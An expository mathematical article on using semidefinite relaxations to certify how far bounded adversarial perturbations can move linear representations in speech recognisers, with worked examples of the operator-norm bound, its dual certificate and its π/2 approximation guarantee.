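# Semidefinite relaxations for certifying the adversarial robustness of speech models

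## Speech recognition, bounded perturbations and certificates

A speech recogniser is a model that turns recorded speech into text. An adversary who adds a faint, computed signal to a recording can make the model write something the speaker never said. Research on adversarial robustness tries to establish how much damage a signal of limited size can do. Semidefinite relaxation gives a proven upper bound on this damage by replacing a maximisation problem that no known algorithm solves efficiently with an easier one whose maximum is at least as large. In speech, the method applies most directly to linear maps, such as one that keeps 200 chosen directions of a short stretch of sound and discards the rest. A bound on a linear map falls far short of a guarantee about the transcript, because it doesn't cover most of the recogniser.

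### From sound to text

A speech recogniser receives a recording as a list of numbers called samples, each giving the sound pressure at one instant. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) treats the recording as a vector of signed 16-bit integers, from −32,768 to 32,767, with 16,000 per second. The recogniser cuts this vector into short overlapping frames. OpenAI's Whisper, introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), uses 25-millisecond frames and starts a new one every 10 milliseconds. At 16,000 samples per second, each frame contains 400 samples and shares 240 of them with the next.

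Most recognisers then turn each frame into spectral features. *BranchShine-CR* (2026), a system that transcribes speech into phonetic symbols, uses a typical method. It multiplies the frame by a smooth window, takes a Fourier transform to find the power at each frequency, pools the powers into 80 bands spaced roughly as human hearing spaces pitch (the mel scale), and takes logarithms. The windowing and the Fourier transform are linear, but squaring amplitudes to get power and taking logarithms are not, so a bound for linear maps applies only up to the squaring step. Some recognisers, such as the original BranchShine model, start from the raw waveform instead.

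The encoder, a deep neural network, then turns the features into a shorter sequence of vectors. Such a vector or sequence is called a representation of the sound, whether an encoder or a simple linear map placed in front of the model computes it. *VISAI OpenSpeech* (Chaksangchaichot, 2026) describes a recogniser for Thai, English and Chinese whose encoder outputs one vector of 768 numbers for every 80 milliseconds of audio.

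That model can produce text from the vectors in two ways. A connectionist temporal classification (CTC) head assigns each vector one of 21,254 labels, including a "blank" that stands for no output. A fixed rule merges consecutive repeated labels and then deletes the blanks, so "a a b blank blank b" becomes "a b b". Alternatively, a decoder network generates the transcript piece by piece, predicting each piece from the audio and the pieces before it.

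Transcripts are usually scored by word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. WER can exceed 100%. A model that turns two spoken words into five wrong ones makes two substitutions and three insertions, which gives a WER of 250%. Radford and colleagues point out that WER also penalises formatting differences that don't change the meaning, and for several datasets they saw it fall by up to half after they standardised the text. Even without an attacker, WER varies a great deal with the recording. In Chaksangchaichot's comparison, Whisper large-v3 gets 2.01% on clean read English and 15.95% on recorded meetings.

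### Perturbations and their size

An adversarial perturbation is a vector δ that an attacker adds to the input x so that the model's output on x + δ is wrong while the recording still sounds much the same. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the sentence that the model should write, and Carlini and Wagner count the attack as a success only when the transcript matches that sentence exactly. An untargeted attack aims to cause any error. Carlini and Wagner found untargeted attacks "usually not interesting" in audio, since a misspelt word is of little use to an adversary. However, *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) studies untargeted attacks that raise the error rate across a whole utterance, which harms anyone who relies on the transcript. The distinction matters less for a guarantee, because if no permitted perturbation can change the transcript, none can change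 it to the attacker's sentence.

"Permitted" needs a measure of size. The ℓ2 norm of δ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the ℓ∞ norm is its largest absolute entry. Take the four samples δ = (2, −4, 4, 8). Their squares sum to 100, so the ℓ2 norm is 10, and the ℓ∞ norm is 8. The perturbation (5, 5, 5, 5) also has ℓ2 norm 10, but its ℓ∞ norm is only 5. For n samples the two are related by

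$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty ,$$

with equality on the right when all entries have the same magnitude. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm that the attacker may use. An ℓ∞ budget caps every entry separately and lets the attacker use the full cap on all of them at once. An ℓ2 budget limits the total energy and lets the attacker spend it on a single click.

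Audio papers often state sizes in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which an amplitude ratio of r corresponds to 20 log₁₀ r. A tenfold ratio is 20 dB, and a factor of two is about 6 dB. Carlini and Wagner compare the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the recording, which makes theirs an ℓ∞ measure. At −30 dB, a recording that peaks at 10,000 admits a perturbation that peaks at about 316. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares energies instead. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) defines it with ℓ2 norms:

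$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}.$$

Here a larger number means a quieter perturbation. At 40 dB the perturbation has 1% of the signal's root-mean-square amplitude, and at 0 dB it has as much energy as the signal.

The two decibel figures are not interchangeable. If a recording's peak is four times its root-mean-square amplitude, a difference of 12 dB, and the perturbation has the same magnitude at every sample, a peak-based figure of −30 dB corresponds to an SNR of only 18 dB. Nafez and colleagues start from a required SNR of at least 27 dB and enforce it by capping the magnitude of each sample of δ at the recording's root-mean-square amplitude divided by 22.4, or about 4.5% of that amplitude. The cap ensures the required SNR but is a stricter condition, because a perturbation with one loud click can exceed the cap while the SNR stays above 27 dB.

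### Attacks bound from below, certificates from above

Fix a recording x, a budget ε and some part h of the recogniser. The quantity of interest is the worst case,

$$D(\varepsilon) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\|_2 ,$$

the furthest that any permitted perturbation can move the representation. An attack is a search for a good δ. The common method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly nudges δ in the direction that increases the damage and pulls it back whenever it exceeds the budget. Whatever damage the search finds is possible, so D(ε) is at least that large. The search may have missed something worse. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) includes an attack of this kind on speech models: with an ℓ2 budget set to an SNR between 0 and 40 dB, it pushes the final hidden layer as far as it can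 from its clean value.

A certificate is a proof that D(ε) is at most some number U. The proof covers every permitted perturbation, including those nobody has thought of. The true worst case, D(ε), lies between the value an attack achieves and U, and the difference between those two numbers is the gap between attack and certificate.

Even for a small image model, the gap between the error rate an attack achieves and the upper bound a certificate proves can be wide. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested a four-layer network that reads handwritten digits, allowing the attacker to change each pixel by up to 0.1. PGD caused errors on 9% of 1,000 test images, and their semidefinite certificate proved that no attack within that limit could cause errors on more than 18%. The worst-case error on those images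 is therefore between 9% and 18%. A certificate based on linear programming, a simpler kind of relaxation, could not certify any of the images, so its upper bound was 100%.

A gap of this sort may come from a loose proof or a weak attack. Raghunathan and colleagues measured how close PGD had come to success by the margin between the model's score for the right digit and its highest score for a wrong one. The average margin was 4.5 on the images they could certify and 1.2 on the rest. A stronger attack might well succeed on some of the second group, in which case PGD's weakness explains part of the gap. A failed certificate does not prove that an attack exists, but the more harmful mistake in practice has been to treat a failed attack as proof of safety. Raghunathan and colleagues recall that one set of new attacks broke seven defences published at a single machine-learning conference in 2018.

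Certificates give upper bounds on the damage an attack can do, so they give lower bounds when papers report robustness instead. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs with both a correct answer and a proof of robustness, is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes. Likewise, a certified radius, a perturbation size below which the output provably stays the same, is a lower bound on the true robust radius. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes such certificates as "rigorous but often conservative".

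### The operator norm for a cap on every entry

For a linear map the worst case has a simple form. If the representation is Ax for some matrix A, then A(x + δ) − Ax = Aδ, and the recording x drops out. One calculation therefore serves every recording. The largest factor by which A can stretch a vector is its operator norm, and its value depends on how one measures the vector before and after:

$$\|A\|_{p\to q} = \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le 1}\ \|A\delta\|_q .$$

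When the budget is in the ℓ2 norm, the right quantity is the 2→2 norm, which equals the largest singular value of A and is easy to compute. When the budget caps each entry of δ at ε, the set of permitted perturbations is a cube instead of a ball, and the exact answer is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|A\delta\|_2 = \varepsilon\,\|A\|_{\infty\to 2}.$$

The cube fits inside a ball of radius ε√n, so one could use the largest singular value instead of the new norm. The resulting bound is valid but can be too large by a factor of up to √n.

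The ball argument can give the same bound for two maps whose largest possible outputs differ. For example, on four samples, one map keeps the first sample and sets the others to zero, while another replaces every sample with the average of the four. Both are rank-1 projections, which keep only the part of the input along one direction, and both have largest singular value 1. If each entry is at most 1 in absolute value, the first map's output has length at most 1, reached at (1, 0, 0, 0), while the averaging map leaves (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, with length 2. The ball argument gives 2 for both maps. The ∞→2 norm is 1 for the first and 2 for the second, so it distinguishes a map that passes little of the attacker's budget to the representation from one that passes all of it.

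Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) built on this difference in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*. They note that a projection of rank r on n dimensions has an ∞→2 norm between √r and √n. Their speech frames have n = 1,200 entries, so a projection of rank 200 could have a norm anywhere from about 14.1 to 34.6. If a classifier receives only the projected input, dividing an ℓ2 certified radius by this norm gives a valid ℓ∞ certified radius. For the same ℓ2 radius, a projection with a norm near the bottom of the range gives an ℓ∞ radius more than twice as large as a projection with a norm at the top.

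The length of Aδ is a convex function of δ, so its maximum over the cube occurs at a corner, where every entry is +1 or −1. The cube has 16 corners for four samples, but 2¹²⁰⁰, a 362-digit number, for a frame of 1,200. Computing the norm exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient method works for all matrices unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. A search that stops at a good corner gives only a lower bound, as an attack does. The upper bound has to come from a relaxation, in this case a semidefinite program.

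### Positive semidefinite matrices and semidefinite programs

A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite, written M ⪰ 0, if xᵀMx ≥ 0 for every vector x. Equivalently, M has no negative eigenvalues. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) is positive semidefinite because its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) has only positive entries but is not positive semidefinite, because its eigenvalues are 3 and −1; for example, x = (1, −1) gives xᵀMx = −2. For any matrix A, the product AᵀA is positive semidefinite because xᵀAᵀAx is the squared length of Ax. Computing the ∞→2 norm of A amounts to maximising δᵀ(AᵀA)δ over the cube, so the matrix in that problem is positive semidefinite.

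A semidefinite program (SDP) optimises a linear function of the entries of a matrix X, subject to linear constraints on those entries and to X ⪰ 0. For example, one SDP maximises the off-diagonal entry of a symmetric 2×2 matrix whose diagonal entries are both 1. The eigenvalues are 1 plus and 1 minus that entry, and X ⪰ 0 requires both to be nonnegative, so the entry must lie between −1 and 1 and the optimum is 1. The constraint X ⪰ 0 is nonlinear but convex, as Vandenberghe and Boyd (1996) stress in *Semidefinite Programming*, so the average of two permitted matrices is also permitted. In a convex problem, every local optimum is also a global optimum. Every SDP has a companion problem called its dual. When the SDP is a maximisation, any feasible solution of the dual gives an upper bound on the optimum, even if the solver stopped early. For the ∞→2 norm, that solution is a list of n numbers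 called a dual certificate, which anyone can check without trusting the program that found it.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies to a specific norm, basis, budget and model component. The basis is the easiest of these to overlook. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) represents a frame as a sum of cosine waves, and in its standard scaling it preserves ℓ2 norms but not ℓ∞ norms. For example, it turns the samples (5, 5, 5, 5) into the coefficients (10, 0, 0, 0), so this perturbation satisfies a cap of 5 on every sample but violates a cap of 5 on every DCT coefficient. The coefficients (5, 5, 5, 5) satisfy the second cap but produce a first sample of about 9.6, which violates the first. Neither set of perturbations contains the other, so an ℓ∞ certificate in the DCT basis, such as those Awasthi and colleagues compute, does not carry over to the waveform at the same budget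 ε.

Some changes to a recording fall outside every small budget of this kind. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) alters a recording's internal speech features and rebuilds the audio with a vocoder, a network that synthesises sound, instead of adding noise to the samples. The paper's results indicate that a recogniser can be less secure than its robustness to additive noise suggests.

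A certificate that an output will not change also does not show that the output was correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same answer for every input, which can be certified everywhere but is useless. They add that an input an attacker has already altered can also be certified, with the wrong answer.

The restriction to one component matters most in speech. An upper bound on Aδ covers only the output of one linear map. The encoder that follows may amplify a small change, and the decoder may turn a small difference in scores into a different word, so a guarantee about the transcript also requires separate bounds on the encoder and the decoder.

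## The semidefinite relaxation of the operator norm

Squaring the ∞→2 norm of a matrix A gives the maximum of a quadratic function over the cube of inputs whose entries lie between −1 and 1:

$$\|A\|_{\infty\to2}^2=\max_{|x_i|\le 1}\ x^\top M x,\qquad M=A^\top A .$$

The entry M_ij is the inner product of columns i and j of A. The diagonal entry M_ii is the squared length of column i, so it measures how far input i moves the output by itself. The off-diagonal entries measure how much two inputs push the output in the same direction. For a speech frame of 1,200 numbers, M is a 1,200 × 1,200 matrix, however many rows A has.

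### The search over signs

By convexity the maximum sits at a sign vector, a corner of the cube whose entries are all +1 or −1, but a speech frame has far too many corners to try one by one. Some matrices allow a shortcut. If M has no negative entries, for example, the all-ones vector is optimal. Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2009), in *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if $p \neq 1,2,\infty$*, show that no shortcut covers every matrix unless P = NP. They start from the maximum cut problem: split the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Build a matrix with one column per node and one row per edge, and in each row put +1 at one end of the edge, −1 at the other end and 0 elsewhere. A sign vector x then assigns each node to a group. The row for an edge outputs 2 or −2 if the edge crosses between groups and 0 if it does not, so

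$$\|Ax\|_2^2 = 4\times(\text{number of edges that cross}).$$

Computing the norm is NP-hard, because an efficient algorithm for it would also efficiently solve maximum cut, which is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 16/17 of the maximum cut, and Hendrickx and Olshevsky deduce that none can approximate the ∞→2 norm of every matrix to within a relative error of about 0.75%.

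*Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (Awasthi, Chatziafratis et al., 2019) points out that a hardness result for approximation holds even for projection matrices. Still, the ∞→2 norm is one of the easier hard cases. *Inapproximability of Matrix $p\rightarrow q$ Norms* (Lee and Tulsiani et al., 2018) describes a sharp divide among p→q norms with p ≥ q. If q ≤ 2 ≤ p, efficient algorithms can approximate the norm within a constant factor; otherwise they cannot achieve even a factor that grows almost polynomially with the size of the matrix. The ∞→2 norm falls in the first case because q = 2.

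### From a vector to a matrix

Written out, xᵀMx is the sum of M_ij x_i x_j over all pairs i and j. It is quadratic in x but linear in the products x_i x_j. Collect the products in a matrix X = xxᵀ. This matrix is positive semidefinite, its diagonal entries x_i² are at most 1, and it has rank one. Conversely, any matrix with all three properties equals xxᵀ for some x in the cube. The rank condition is the only one that is not convex, so the relaxation drops it:

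$$\max_X\ \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}X_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad X\succeq0,\quad X_{ii}\le1\ \text{ for every } i .$$

This is the primal program. For every x in the cube, the matrix xxᵀ is still feasible and has the same value as before, so the optimum is at least the squared norm. The optimum may be larger because the program also admits matrices of higher rank. d'Aspremont and Boyd (2003), in *Relaxations and Randomized methods for nonconvex QCQPs*, apply the same step to a much wider class of problems with quadratic objectives and constraints.

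A positive semidefinite X always has the form X_ij = v_i · v_j for some vectors v_1, …, v_n, and the diagonal constraint limits each vector's length to 1. So the relaxation replaces each number x_i with a vector, and two unit vectors can be at any angle to each other rather than only agreeing or disagreeing as two signs do.

Three inputs are enough to show the difference. Among three signs, at least two agree, so the sum x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ is either 3 or −1, and averaging over sign vectors cannot bring it below −1. Three unit vectors in a plane, 120° apart, have inner products of −½, which sum to −1.5. *Simplicial faces of the set of correlation matrices* (2018) gives the usual names for the two sets. The cut polytope consists of all averages of the matrices xxᵀ for sign vectors x. The elliptope consists of all positive semidefinite matrices with ones on the diagonal, and it is strictly larger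 from n = 3 onwards. The relaxation also allows diagonal entries below 1, but raising them to 1 keeps X positive semidefinite and never lowers the objective, because M has no negative diagonal entries, so it is enough to maximise over the elliptope.

### The dual program

To bound the primal program from above, attach a price y_i ≥ 0 to each constraint X_ii ≤ 1. For any permitted X, the slack 1 − X_ii is nonnegative, so adding y_i(1 − X_ii) for every i can only increase the objective. Rearranged, the new expression is

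$$\sum_i y_i\;+\;\sum_{i,j}\bigl(M-\mathrm{diag}(y)\bigr)_{ij}X_{ij},$$

where diag(y) is the diagonal matrix with the prices on its diagonal. Now let X be any positive semidefinite matrix, with no limit on its diagonal. If M − diag(y) has a positive eigenvalue, a large multiple of the matching eigenvector's matrix makes the expression as large as one likes, and the bound is useless. If it has none, the second sum is never positive, and the best choice is X = 0, which leaves Σy_i. Choosing the prices that make this bound smallest gives the dual program:

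$$\min_y\ \sum_i y_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{diag}(y)-M\succeq0 .$$

The condition y_i ≥ 0 need not be stated separately, because the diagonal entries of a positive semidefinite matrix are nonnegative, so y_i ≥ M_ii.

The proof that a feasible y bounds the norm does not even need X. For every x in the cube,

$$x^\top Mx\;\le\;x^\top\mathrm{diag}(y)\,x\;=\;\sum_i y_ix_i^2\;\le\;\sum_i y_i .$$

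The left inequality holds because diag(y) − M is positive semidefinite, and the right one holds because x_i² ≤ 1. The ∞→2 norm of A is therefore at most √(Σy_i), so a perturbation with ℓ∞ norm at most ε changes the output by at most ε√(Σy_i) in the ℓ2 norm.

The two programs have the same optimal value. *Optimal solution ranks in the Max-Cut semidefinite relaxation* (2026) explains why for the maximum-cut version, and the same argument applies here: the identity matrix is strictly feasible, which rules out a duality gap. Using the dual therefore does not loosen the bound further, and all of its looseness comes from dropping the rank condition. Tropp (2008) shows in *Column Subset Selection, Matrix Factorization, and Eigenvalue Optimization* that for an optimal X, the optimal dual variable y_i is the i-th diagonal entry of MX.

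One checks a certificate by computing the smallest eigenvalue of diag(y) − M and confirming that it is not negative. The sum of the y_i is then an upper bound on the squared norm. Numerical solvers often return a y for which this eigenvalue is slightly negative, say −η. Tropp gives a repair that amounts to adding η to every y_i, which raises the smallest eigenvalue to zero and increases the bound on the squared norm by nη. With n = 1,200, η = 0.001 and an original sum of 400, the new sum is 401.2, so the bound on the norm rises from 20 to 20.03.

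### Why a search for x cannot certify

Searching for a good x gives only a lower bound on the norm. In a footnote to their 2020 paper, Awasthi and colleagues therefore rule out fast methods that may stop at a local optimum.

Four nodes joined in a ring show how badly a search can stall. The edge matrix described above is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\0&1&-1&0\\0&0&1&-1\\-1&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

At x = (1, 1, −1, −1), two of the four edges cross, and the squared length of Ax is 8. Flipping any one sign leaves it at 8, so a search that flips one sign at a time and moves only when the value improves stops there. Projected gradient ascent, the usual attack method, also stops there. The gradient of xᵀMx at this point is (4, 4, −4, −4), so a step along it moves every entry outside the cube, and the projection returns each one to its previous value. Both methods therefore find a length of 2.83,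 although the norm is 4, reached at x = (1, −1, 1, −1), where all four edges cross and the squared length is 16.

The certificate y = (4, 4, 4, 4) proves that x = (1, −1, 1, −1) is optimal. The largest eigenvalue of M is 4, so diag(y) − M is positive semidefinite. The entries of y sum to 16, so xᵀMx is at most 16 for every x in the cube, and (1, −1, 1, −1) attains this bound.

On larger problems, there is usually a gap between the lower and upper bounds. d'Aspremont and Boyd divide a set of items into two groups at the lowest total cost, which is also an optimisation over sign vectors. When the problem is written as a maximisation, their best partition reaches 1,372 and their dual bound is 1,641, so they know only that the optimum lies between the two. More search could raise the lower bound. Reducing the upper bound would require a proof that goes beyond this relaxation, because no choice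 of y gives a bound below 1,641.

### Three columns at 120°

The smallest instructive case of a loose bound has two outputs and three inputs. Let the columns of A be unit vectors in the plane at angles of 120°:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\[2pt]0&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix},\qquad
M=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\[2pt]-\tfrac12&1&-\tfrac12\\[2pt]-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

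The three columns sum to zero, so the output for x = (1, 1, 1) is zero. For x = (1, 1, −1), the output is the first two columns minus the third, which equals −2 times the third column and has length 2. All other sign vectors are equivalent to one of these by symmetry, so the largest squared length is 4 and the norm is exactly 2.

M is positive semidefinite with ones on its diagonal, so X = M is feasible for the relaxation. The three diagonal terms of the objective contribute 3 and the six off-diagonal terms contribute ¼ each, for a total of 4.5. On the dual side, M has eigenvalues 0, 1.5 and 1.5, so y = (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) is feasible, and it sums to 4.5. Since the two values match, both X and y are optimal. The certified bound on the norm is √4.5 ≈ 2.121, about 6% above the true value.

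The relaxation exceeds the true value because it replaces signs with vectors, which can point at any angle. An attacker has to set each input to a sign, so at least two of the three inputs must agree, although the columns of M would give a larger value if all three disagreed with one another. The vectors can all disagree by pointing 120° apart. Up to a factor of two in M, this is the maximum cut problem on a triangle, where the best cut contains two edges and the relaxation gives 2.25.

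When the optimal X has rank one, it equals xxᵀ for a sign vector x, and the bound is exact. *Computing the Grothendieck constant of some graph classes* (2011) reports that it is NP-complete to decide whether the relaxation of a quadratic maximisation over signs is exact. In the worst case, the bound exceeds the true maximum by a fixed factor that does not depend on n.

### Reweighting the inputs

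Enclosing the cube in a ball gives the simple bound of √n times the largest singular value of A. This bound corresponds to setting every y_i in the dual to the largest eigenvalue of M. That choice is optimal for the columns at 120°, but it can be much worse than optimal when the inputs differ in strength.

For A = diag(1, 3), the largest singular value is 3, so the simple bound is 3√2 ≈ 4.243. The maximum output length over the square is √10 ≈ 3.162, attained at x = (1, 1), where the output is (1, 3). The dual gives this value exactly. Here M = diag(1, 9), and y = (1, 9) is feasible because diag(y) − M = 0. Its entries sum to 10, so the dual bound is √10.

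The simple bound fails because it replaces the square by the circle of radius √2 around it. That circle contains the point (0, √2), at which the attacker has put the whole budget on the strong input and exceeded the cap of 1. Any weights α_i ≥ 0 that sum to n define another region that contains the cube, namely the ellipsoid

$$\sum_i\alpha_ix_i^2\le n .$$

Awasthi and colleagues (2020) construct a certificate from positive weights α_i. They divide each M_ij by √(α_i α_j), take the largest eigenvalue λ of the resulting matrix, and set y_i = λα_i. This y is feasible and sums to nλ, the maximum of xᵀMx over the ellipsoid. Minimising over the weights gives the best bound from any axis-aligned ellipsoid, which is the value of the relaxation.

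For the matrix diag(1, 3), the best weights are 0.2 and 1.8. The ellipse then extends to 3.162 along the weak input and 1.054 along the strong one. An input at either extreme produces an output of length √10, so both directions are equally useful to the attacker.

Tropp reaches the same optimisation through Pietsch factorisation, which writes A = TD, where D is diagonal and its squared entries sum to 1. For x in the cube, Dx has length at most 1, so Ax has length at most the largest singular value of T. In the example, D has squared entries 0.1 and 0.9, and T is √10 times the identity. Tropp shows that finding the D that gives the smallest bound is the dual of the semidefinite program for maximum cut, which is the program above.

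Another choice of y, also easy to write down by hand, sets each entry to the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of M. Each diagonal entry of diag(y) − M is then at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, so the matrix is positive semidefinite. The resulting bound on the squared norm is the sum of the absolute values of all entries of M. The table compares the bounds on the two examples and on a five-input map that applies the 120° matrix to three inputs and diag(1, 3) to the other two. All figures are squared norms.

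| Map | True value | Relaxation | n × largest eigenvalue of M | Sum of absolute entries of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columns at 120° | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| diag(1, 3) | 10 | 10 | 18 | 10 |
| Both together | 14 | 14.5 | 45 | 16 |

Each hand-made bound matches the relaxation on one of the small maps. On the combined map the relaxation is tighter than both, because it can assign equal multipliers to the three balanced inputs and unequal multipliers to the other two. The eigenvalue bound is the loosest because it uses the same multiplier for all five inputs, and one strong input determines its value.

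### Projections

The maps of most interest for speech are projections. An orthogonal projection P of rank r satisfies Pᵀ = P and P² = P. Therefore PᵀP = P, and the matrix M in both programs is P.

The norm of P lies between √r and √n. The upper bound holds because a projection never lengthens a vector and no x in the cube is longer than √n. The lower bound comes from choosing each sign of x by a separate fair coin flip. The products x_i x_j with i ≠ j then average to zero and the squares x_i² equal 1, so the average of xᵀPx is the sum of the diagonal entries of P, which is r for a projection. At least one sign vector gives a value at least as large as this average, so the squared norm is at least r.

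The certified bound has the same limits. Setting every y_i to 1 is feasible because P has no eigenvalue above 1, and this gives a bound of √n. A nonzero projection has an eigenvalue of 1, so the y_i cannot all equal the same value below 1. Any improvement on √n therefore requires unequal y_i.

Where a projection falls in this range depends on the subspace V onto which it projects. Its norm is the largest ℓ1 norm, or sum of absolute entries, of any unit vector in V. To prove this, note that the length of a vector in V is the largest inner product it has with a unit vector v in V, and that v · Px = v · x because P leaves v unchanged. So

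$$\|P\|_{\infty\to2}=\max_{|x_i|\le1}\ \max_{\substack{v\in V\\ \|v\|_2=1}} v\cdot x=\max_{\substack{v\in V\\ \|v\|_2=1}}\ \max_{|x_i|\le1} v\cdot x=\max_{\substack{v\in V\\ \|v\|_2=1}}\|v\|_1 .$$

The last step holds because the best x matches the sign of every entry of v.

A unit vector with k nonzero entries has ℓ1 norm at most √k, while one whose n entries all have equal size has ℓ1 norm √n. A projection therefore has a small norm when no unit vector in its subspace spreads its weight over many entries. Awasthi and colleagues show in the 2019 paper that even if each of r orthonormal basis vectors has ℓ1 norm at most κ, the norm of the projection can be as large as κ√r, but no larger. The projection that keeps r coordinates and discards the rest reaches this bound, because each basis vector has ℓ1 norm 1 and their normalised sum has ℓ1 norm √r.

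The same paper gives an example using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. In the DCT basis, 200-dimensional subspaces captured more than 99% of the signal in each colour channel. With n = 1,024, the norms could range from 14.1 to 32, and they were between 19 and 21.

For sound, the choice of basis can move a projection's norm from one end of the range to the other. For example, a rank-1 projection can keep a single cosine wave in a frame of 1,200 samples. In the DCT basis, the wave is one coordinate and the norm is 1. In the waveform basis, the wave spreads over all the samples, and its ℓ1 norm is typically about 0.9√n, or 31. An attacker who may change every sample by ε can match the sign of each change to the sign of the wave and move the output by about 31ε. An attacker who may change every DCT coefficient by ε can move the output by only ε, because the projection removes the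 changes to the other 1,199 coefficients.

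## How close the relaxation is to the true norm

For the three columns at 120°, the certified norm was about 6% above the true one. For any linear map, regardless of the number of inputs, the relaxation overestimates the ∞→2 norm by a factor of at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.253. The proof converts the matrix X that solves the primal program into a perturbation and shows that the resulting output change is at least about 80% as large as the certified bound.

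### Cutting the vectors with a random plane

An optimal X with ones on its diagonal has entries X_ij = v_i · v_j for some unit vectors v_1, …, v_n. We can turn these vectors into signs by drawing a random vector g with independent standard normal entries, then setting s_i = 1 if g · v_i ≥ 0 and s_i = −1 otherwise. Vectors on the same side of the plane perpendicular to g therefore get the same sign.

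The plane separates two vectors at angle θ with probability θ/π. The product s_i s_j is −1 when it separates them and 1 when it does not, so the average product is 1 − 2θ/π. Since cos θ = v_i · v_j, this equals

$$\mathbb{E}[s_is_j]=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

Summing over all pairs gives the average squared output length for the random signs:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[s^\top Ms\bigr]=\frac{2}{\pi}\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}\arcsin(X_{ij}).$$

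The relaxation's value is the same sum without the arcsine and the factor 2/π. Comparing the two sums term by term doesn't work, because M may have entries of both signs. The power series of the arcsine solves the problem:

$$\arcsin t=t+\frac{t^3}{6}+\frac{3t^5}{40}+\cdots,$$

with no negative coefficients. For every k, the matrix with entries X_ij^k is positive semidefinite, because (v_i · v_j)^k is the inner product of two longer vectors that list all products of k entries of v_i and of v_j. And if M and Y are both positive semidefinite, ΣM_ij Y_ij is never negative: Y is a sum of matrices wwᵀ, and each of them contributes wᵀMw ≥ 0. Every term of the series after the first therefore adds a nonnegative amount to the sum, and dropping those terms leaves

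$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[s^\top Ms\bigr]\;\ge\;\frac{2}{\pi}\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}X_{ij}.$$

At least one sign vector does at least as well as the average, so the true maximum is at least 2/π ≈ 0.637 of the relaxation's value. This maximum is the square of the true norm, so the true norm is at least √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 of the certified one.

On the columns at 120°, the random plane gives an average squared length of 4, which is the true maximum, while the guarantee is only 2/π × 4.5 ≈ 2.86. Each pair of vectors has inner product −½, and the arcsine of −½ is −π/6, so the average product of two signs is 2/π × (−π/6) = −⅓. The average squared length is therefore 3 + 6 × (−½) × (−⅓) = 4.

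The signs s also form a concrete perturbation, so solving the relaxation bounds the norm from both sides. If the certified norm is 20 and the best of a thousand random planes gives an output of length 19, the certificate for that matrix is at most about 5% too high, which is a much tighter guarantee than the general theorem gives.

The theorem applies to the optimum of the relaxation. If a solver stops early with a dual certificate whose sum is 2% above the optimum, the overestimate of the norm can reach 26.6% instead of 25.3%.

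### Matrices that reach π/2

For positive semidefinite M, the largest possible ratio between the relaxation and the true maximum is exactly π/2, which is called the little Grothendieck constant. A construction with evenly spread columns shows why no smaller bound holds for every such M.

If the columns of A are m unit vectors u_1, …, u_m spread evenly over the sphere in d dimensions, with m much larger than d, then M has entries u_i · u_j, and its nonzero eigenvalues all equal m/d. The certificate y_i = m/d proves that the squared norm is at most m²/d. The relaxation cannot give a smaller bound, because v_i = u_i attains this value.

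To push the output in a direction w, an attacker should give input i the sign of u_i · w. The output length is then m times the average of |u · w| over the sphere. In two dimensions that average is 2/π, and the relaxation exceeds the true squared norm by a factor of π²/8 ≈ 1.234. In three dimensions the average is ½ and the factor is 4/3, and in ten dimensions the factor is 1.494. As the dimension d grows, u · w behaves increasingly like a normal variable with variance 1/d, whose average absolute value is √(2/(πd)), so the factor tends to π/2.

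This M is a multiple of a projection of rank d, so the constant does not improve if a speech certificate considers only projections. However, the bound is exact when a projection's norm is at either end of its range. The norm reaches its minimum of √r only when the projection keeps r coordinates and discards the rest, and the certificate then equals the norm. When the norm is at its maximum of √n, the certificate cannot exceed it. The loose cases lie in between. Heilman, Jones and Malavolta (2026), in *Primal/Dual Method for the Grothendieck Constant*, describe a family of them. These are projections onto the Hermite polynomials of any fixed degree, in a space of functions of many Gaussian variables, and all approach π/2. The columns on a sphere correspond to degree one.

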